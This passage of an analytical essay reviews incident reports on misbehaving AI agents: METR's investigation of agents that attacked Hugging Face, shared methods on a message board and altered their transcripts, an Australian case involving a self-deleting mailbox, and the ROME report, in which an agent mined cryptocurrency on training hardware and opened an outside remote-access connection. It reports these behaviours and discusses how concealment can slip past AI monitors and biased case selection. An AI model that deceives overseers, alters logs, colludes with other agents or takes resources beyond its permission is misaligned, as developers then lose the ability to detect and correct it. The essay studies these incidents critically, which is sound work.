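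The text also helped distinguish hiding from failing to report. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the "task [is] impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the conduct outside the group, and none of them did so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had nobody to tell. These are poor excuses, but they aren't plans to keep OpenAI from finding out.

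For the Australian case, a few lines of reasoning text from the agent that created the mailbox might be more useful than all the public records. METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents establish how an agent's reasoning developed and whether it took active steps to deceive people. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

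### How far to trust the Hugging Face findings

The Mythos Preview episodes with innocent-looking reasoning suggest that an agent can have a motive it doesn't write down. METR's finding that agents rarely wrote about deceiving people therefore doesn't establish that they rarely tried to deceive them.

The investigators also couldn't read most of the material themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

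Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because the agents' software environments had restarted. About 7% contained entries that agents had altered. The alterations METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, but it may have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions with METR in advance, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR considers none of the unexplained removals important to its conclusions. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training, which is a bigger gap here. The investigation therefore shows what many agents wrote about their reasons, but not which training pressure, if any, led them to think that way.

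### ROME and the diverted hardware

The third case is the closest to the unapproved overnight job on a university cluster. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes an incident on training servers at Alibaba Cloud. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software and using a command line. In some runs, the agent used the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another episode, it opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company.

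The team didn't notice anything wrong in the training results. Alibaba Cloud's firewall then reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured server or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred across different runs, the team compared the alert times with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed the model starting the commands responsible.

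Nobody had asked the agent to mine cryptocurrency or open the connection, and its tasks didn't require either, so there is good evidence of unauthorised use. There is little evidence that the agent was trying to save resources, since the mining raised costs and took hardware away from training.

There is much less evidence of hiding. *Let It Flow* mentions no altered logs, disguised programs or false reports by the agent in its account of the incident, and it quotes no reasoning text. It describes the mining as "quietly diverting compute away from training", but "quietly" may mean only that the training results gave no warning. The same passage lists concealing side objectives and manipulating logs among the deceptive behaviours that a trustworthy agent should avoid, but this list is part of a general classification of risks, and the paper doesn't report that ROME did either.

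The timing doesn't suggest hiding either. The team found no clear pattern in when the violations occurred, whereas an agent trying to avoid the staff might mine mostly at night. The outside connection is more ambiguous. The paper points out that such a connection can weaken supervision, but that doesn't show the agent opened it for that reason.

The paper attributes the conduct to "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, meaning roughly that the agent picked up a means that could serve many goals. It reports no experiment to support this and doesn't explain how cryptocurrency would have helped an agent fix software. The reward may instead have measured only whether the task succeeded, so that an episode with some mining scored as well as one without. The mining could then have persisted through training even if it was never specifically encouraged. The logs show which program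 gave the commands but not where the idea came from, which might have been something the agent read while working.

The team could have tested for concealment by telling the agent in some runs that staff were monitoring processor use, and checking whether the mining stopped only in those runs.

The team wrote new tasks containing security traps and created examples of an agent completing them safely, for use in later training. Training on these examples seems less likely to teach an agent to hide than penalizing it for each firewall alert. But it also changes the agent, so the team can't use later runs to learn why the original version behaved as it did.

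### What case reports leave out

None of these reports gives a rate for the incidents. *Let It Flow* groups the problems into three categories but doesn't report how often each occurred. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded runs, so its account is consistent with anywhere from a few episodes of mining to thousands.

METR's figures are more detailed, but they come from a selected group. OpenAI selected transcripts mainly by searching for agents that had used the shared message board, so the 7% with alterations is a share of those agents, not of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. If the total was 30,000, the 96 altered transcripts that METR's search identified would be about 0.3% of all runs. The true share could be higher, because nobody searched the other agents' transcripts.

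The 96 aren't independent either, because agents shared their methods and many tried something only after reading about another agent's success. For many purposes, the Hugging Face attack is one observation about a connected group of agents, and a researcher who counted each transcript as a separate decision to deceive would greatly overestimate the evidence.

The reports also lack controls. In the Hugging Face case, many agents had an impossible task, expected a strict scorer and could talk to each other. METR gives a plausible account of how each factor contributed, but nobody has published a comparison in which similar agents had solvable tasks or no way to communicate, so we can't tell how much each factor mattered. A developer can sometimes add controls afterwards, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it replayed its own test incident under altered conditions.

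The most serious omission is the harmless runs that nobody examined. Suppose that 1% of agents doing this kind of research are trying to hide, and that half of those would use a mailbox that deletes itself. How strongly using such a mailbox is evidence of concealment depends on how many of the other 99% would use one too.

| Harmless agents that use a self-deleting mailbox | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an agent with such a mailbox is hiding |
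|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 34% |
| 10% | 5 | 5% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1% |

Nobody has published the figure for the first column. Asymmetric started from reports of rogue activity, so it had little reason to collect examples of agents that used disposable mailboxes, found their statistics and did nothing else.

Selection also works in the other direction, because agents that are noisy, or that harm someone able to complain, are more likely to be reported. A firewall alarm exposed ROME, and the attack on Hugging Face became public because the company disclosed it. OpenAI found the Australian incidents only after that attack prompted it to search its records. An agent that hid successfully would be missing from these reports, just as insiders who were never caught are missing from the SEC's files.

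A developer could reduce both problems by choosing low-footprint runs at random, including ones that set off no alarm, and giving investigators the commands, settings and reasoning text for each. This would show how often ordinary agents use disposable accounts, leave incomplete records or run jobs when nobody is watching, and how unusual a mailbox like the one in the Australian case is. Investigators could still miss an agent that hid its reasons even in the reasoning text.
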